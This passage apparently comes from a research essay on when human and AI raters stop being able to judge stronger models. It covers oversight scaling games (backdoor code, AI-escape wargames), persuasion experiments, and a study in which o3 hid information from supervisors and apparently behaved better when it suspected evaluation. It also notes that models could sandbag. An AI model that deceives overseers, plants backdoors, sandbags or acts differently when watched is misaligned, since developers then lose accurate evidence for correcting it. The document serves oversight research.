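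The overseer wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, 24% when it is 200 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena. They expected a curve with three parts. Models below some minimum ability all play equally badly, then skill rises in a straight line, and above some higher level extra ability stops helping. A simple counting game fitted this shape well. From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general rating is 400 points higher:

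| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw that the opponent planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes debate as the most successful of the four games, but at this gap the debate judge is less than two percentage points more accurate than chance. A judge who picks a side at random is right half of the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games.

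The percentages are projections that assume the straight lines continue. They also assume the best possible number of steps in what Engels and colleagues call nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose an overseer beats an equally able opponent 91% of the time, skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and the model to be overseen has a general rating 400 points higher. Oversight in one step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, the overall success rate falls to 56%. This multiplication is also a reason to keep the chain of judges short in a human test.

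Of the games, backdoor code is the most similar to rating programs. Stronger opponents won more often, mainly because more of their planted flaws worked. Working flaws from stronger models were no harder to detect. Even the strongest opponents did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers, so the 10% estimate goes well beyond the observed results. For raters, this means a model can become much more able without its errors becoming harder to catch.

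The shape of the curves matters more here than the percentages. A developer who tests two models on a flat part of a curve will see no change in the raters' judgement and may wrongly conclude that it will stay the same. The slopes also differed between games, so a threshold found on one task is weak evidence about another. The overseers were all AI models, and the researchers told the opponents to deceive them. The results may differ when people judge errors that arise by accident in training.

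*FormalJudge* (2026) tested how well AI judges detect deception by agents, pairing each of four sizes of judge with each of four sizes of agent, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy fell as the agents grew, smaller judges did worse than larger ones, and telling judges to reason step by step didn't reliably help. The paper promotes an alternative method that held up better, which turns an agent's claims into logical statements that software can check. This requires claims precise enough to check, so it wouldn't help much with essays or advice.

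### Early signs

The full grid takes months, so a developer also needs cheaper measurements between rounds. Four are worth considering.

The time an expert takes to find a flaw is easy to record. Suppose the median is ten minutes for one model's wrong outputs and 40 for the next model's. Raters with three minutes will miss most of the new errors, whatever their approval rate. The developer has to count each flaw that experts never found as taking longer than the time allowed. Otherwise the median could fall because it leaves out the errors that are hardest to find. Longer outputs also take more time to check, even if the flaw is obvious.

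Shorter time limits give an earlier warning. The developer randomly assigns raters a limit of one, three or ten minutes. If they accept 50%, 30% and 20% of the old model's wrong outputs, respectively, and 60%, 45% and 30% of the new model's, then raters now need ten minutes to reach the error rate they used to reach in three. The one-minute group should reach its threshold before the three-minute group, so its results show what the three-minute group may face next. This is the best of the four signs because the developer controls the time limit and can measure both error rates against an answer key. It detects only errors that raters would find with more time, not those that require knowledge they lack.

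Errors that only AI critics find reveal some of what experts overlook. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching some animals, marking them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for errors:

estimated errors = (found by experts × found by critic) / found by both

If experts find 40 errors, a critic finds 50, and 25 are the same, there are about 80 errors in total and the experts catch half. If on the next model the experts find 30, the critic finds 50, and only 15 are the same, there are about 100 errors and the experts catch 30%. This estimate assumes that the experts and the critic miss errors independently. Some errors will fool both, so the true total is probably higher. Critics also report errors that don't exist, so somebody has to confirm each one, which nobody can do once the model is past the experts' own threshold.

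Agreement between experts should fall as outputs become harder to judge. If two experts are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on about 91% of yes-or-no verdicts. At 80% they agree on 68%, and when both are guessing, 50%. Experts sometimes disagree even on ordinary work. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), human graders gave exactly the same score to 82% of 50 answers written by people. A developer should therefore have experts judge old and new outputs in the same sessions, and check whether they agree less on the new ones. Stable agreement is only weak evidence that experts can still judge the outputs, since they can make the same errors.

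### The persuasion experiments

One worry is that models already persuade people so well that raters cannot resist them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and AISI, ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again.

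AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than randomly chosen people did, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching against the same AI narrowed the debaters' gap to 4.1 points. AI also moved opinions 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised donations by 21 pence over a neutral conversation, while canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

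Volume seems to be the main reason for AI's advantage over the coached debaters. AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. The advantage disappeared when the researchers held AI to human length and speed. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion closely, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

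Experiments on whether AI can change people's opinions don't directly measure whether it can mislead raters about correctness. A policy proposal has no answer key, so a shift in opinion towards it can't be scored as right or wrong, and the experiments yield no false positive rate. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, whereas a model trained on approval may never get such an instruction. Raters also have a different job from the participants, since developers pay them to look for errors and often give them sources to check.

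Persuasion that makes right and wrong answers more convincing by the same amount also leaves d′ unchanged. To show that raters are being misled, an experiment would have to make the AI defend right answers to some people and wrong answers to others, and find that its arguments increased approval of the wrong answers more.

People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). They weren't asked to check anything, and an automatic fact-checker decided which claims were inaccurate, but the result is consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that raters accepted invented statistics. It also suggests an easy test, which is for the developer to cap the length of outputs and see whether raters catch more errors. If they do, the amount of text was helping errors go unnoticed.

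### Objections

**Answer keys are scarce beyond expert ability.** The grid measures thresholds for people weaker than the best judges, but developers most want to know the threshold for the best judges. A program can sometimes check the final answer to a mathematics problem that experts can't solve. Cotra suggests comparing a model's stock-price predictions with later prices, but waiting a year for the results makes this useless for deciding when to stop a training run. Cotra also suggests giving experts and ordinary people the best available help and seeing whether they reach the same judgements. If they do, either the help works or it misleads both groups equally.

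Cotra expects that techniques that work for people at several skill levels would probably keep working when a model becomes slightly better than the best of them. A commenter on the post was less hopeful, arguing that business owners have hired lawyers to write contracts for centuries and still have no good way to get the contracts that an owner with legal expertise would get. The grid can test Cotra's view on novices and trained raters, but applying the result to experts is an extrapolation.

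Raters' d′ may fall abruptly. Suppose the developer sets the warning line at a d′ of 0.5 and experts are at 1.9. If d′ falls by 0.4 with each new model, the developer has three models' notice. If it falls by two points in one step, the developer has none. Testing checkpoints between releases makes the steps smaller, and a higher warning line gives earlier notice but causes more false alarms. If novices' judgement collapsed between two models, the developer should expect the same of experts, whose judgement might still collapse even if novices' declined steadily.

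**Models may recognise the test.** *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) describes an attempt to train OpenAI's o3 out of covert actions, such as hiding information from its supervisors. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found evidence that this belief made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests.

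A model that behaves this way could make raters seem further from their threshold than they are. It could also hold back its ability and be ranked too low among models. Stored outputs from ordinary use reduce the first problem, because the model wrote them before anyone chose them for checking. They have no answer key, so experts must audit them, but a small sample is enough for a comparison. If raters accept 30% of wrong outputs on the hidden tasks and 45% of wrong outputs from ordinary use, and the two sets are about equally difficult, the developer should base its plans on the 45% figure.
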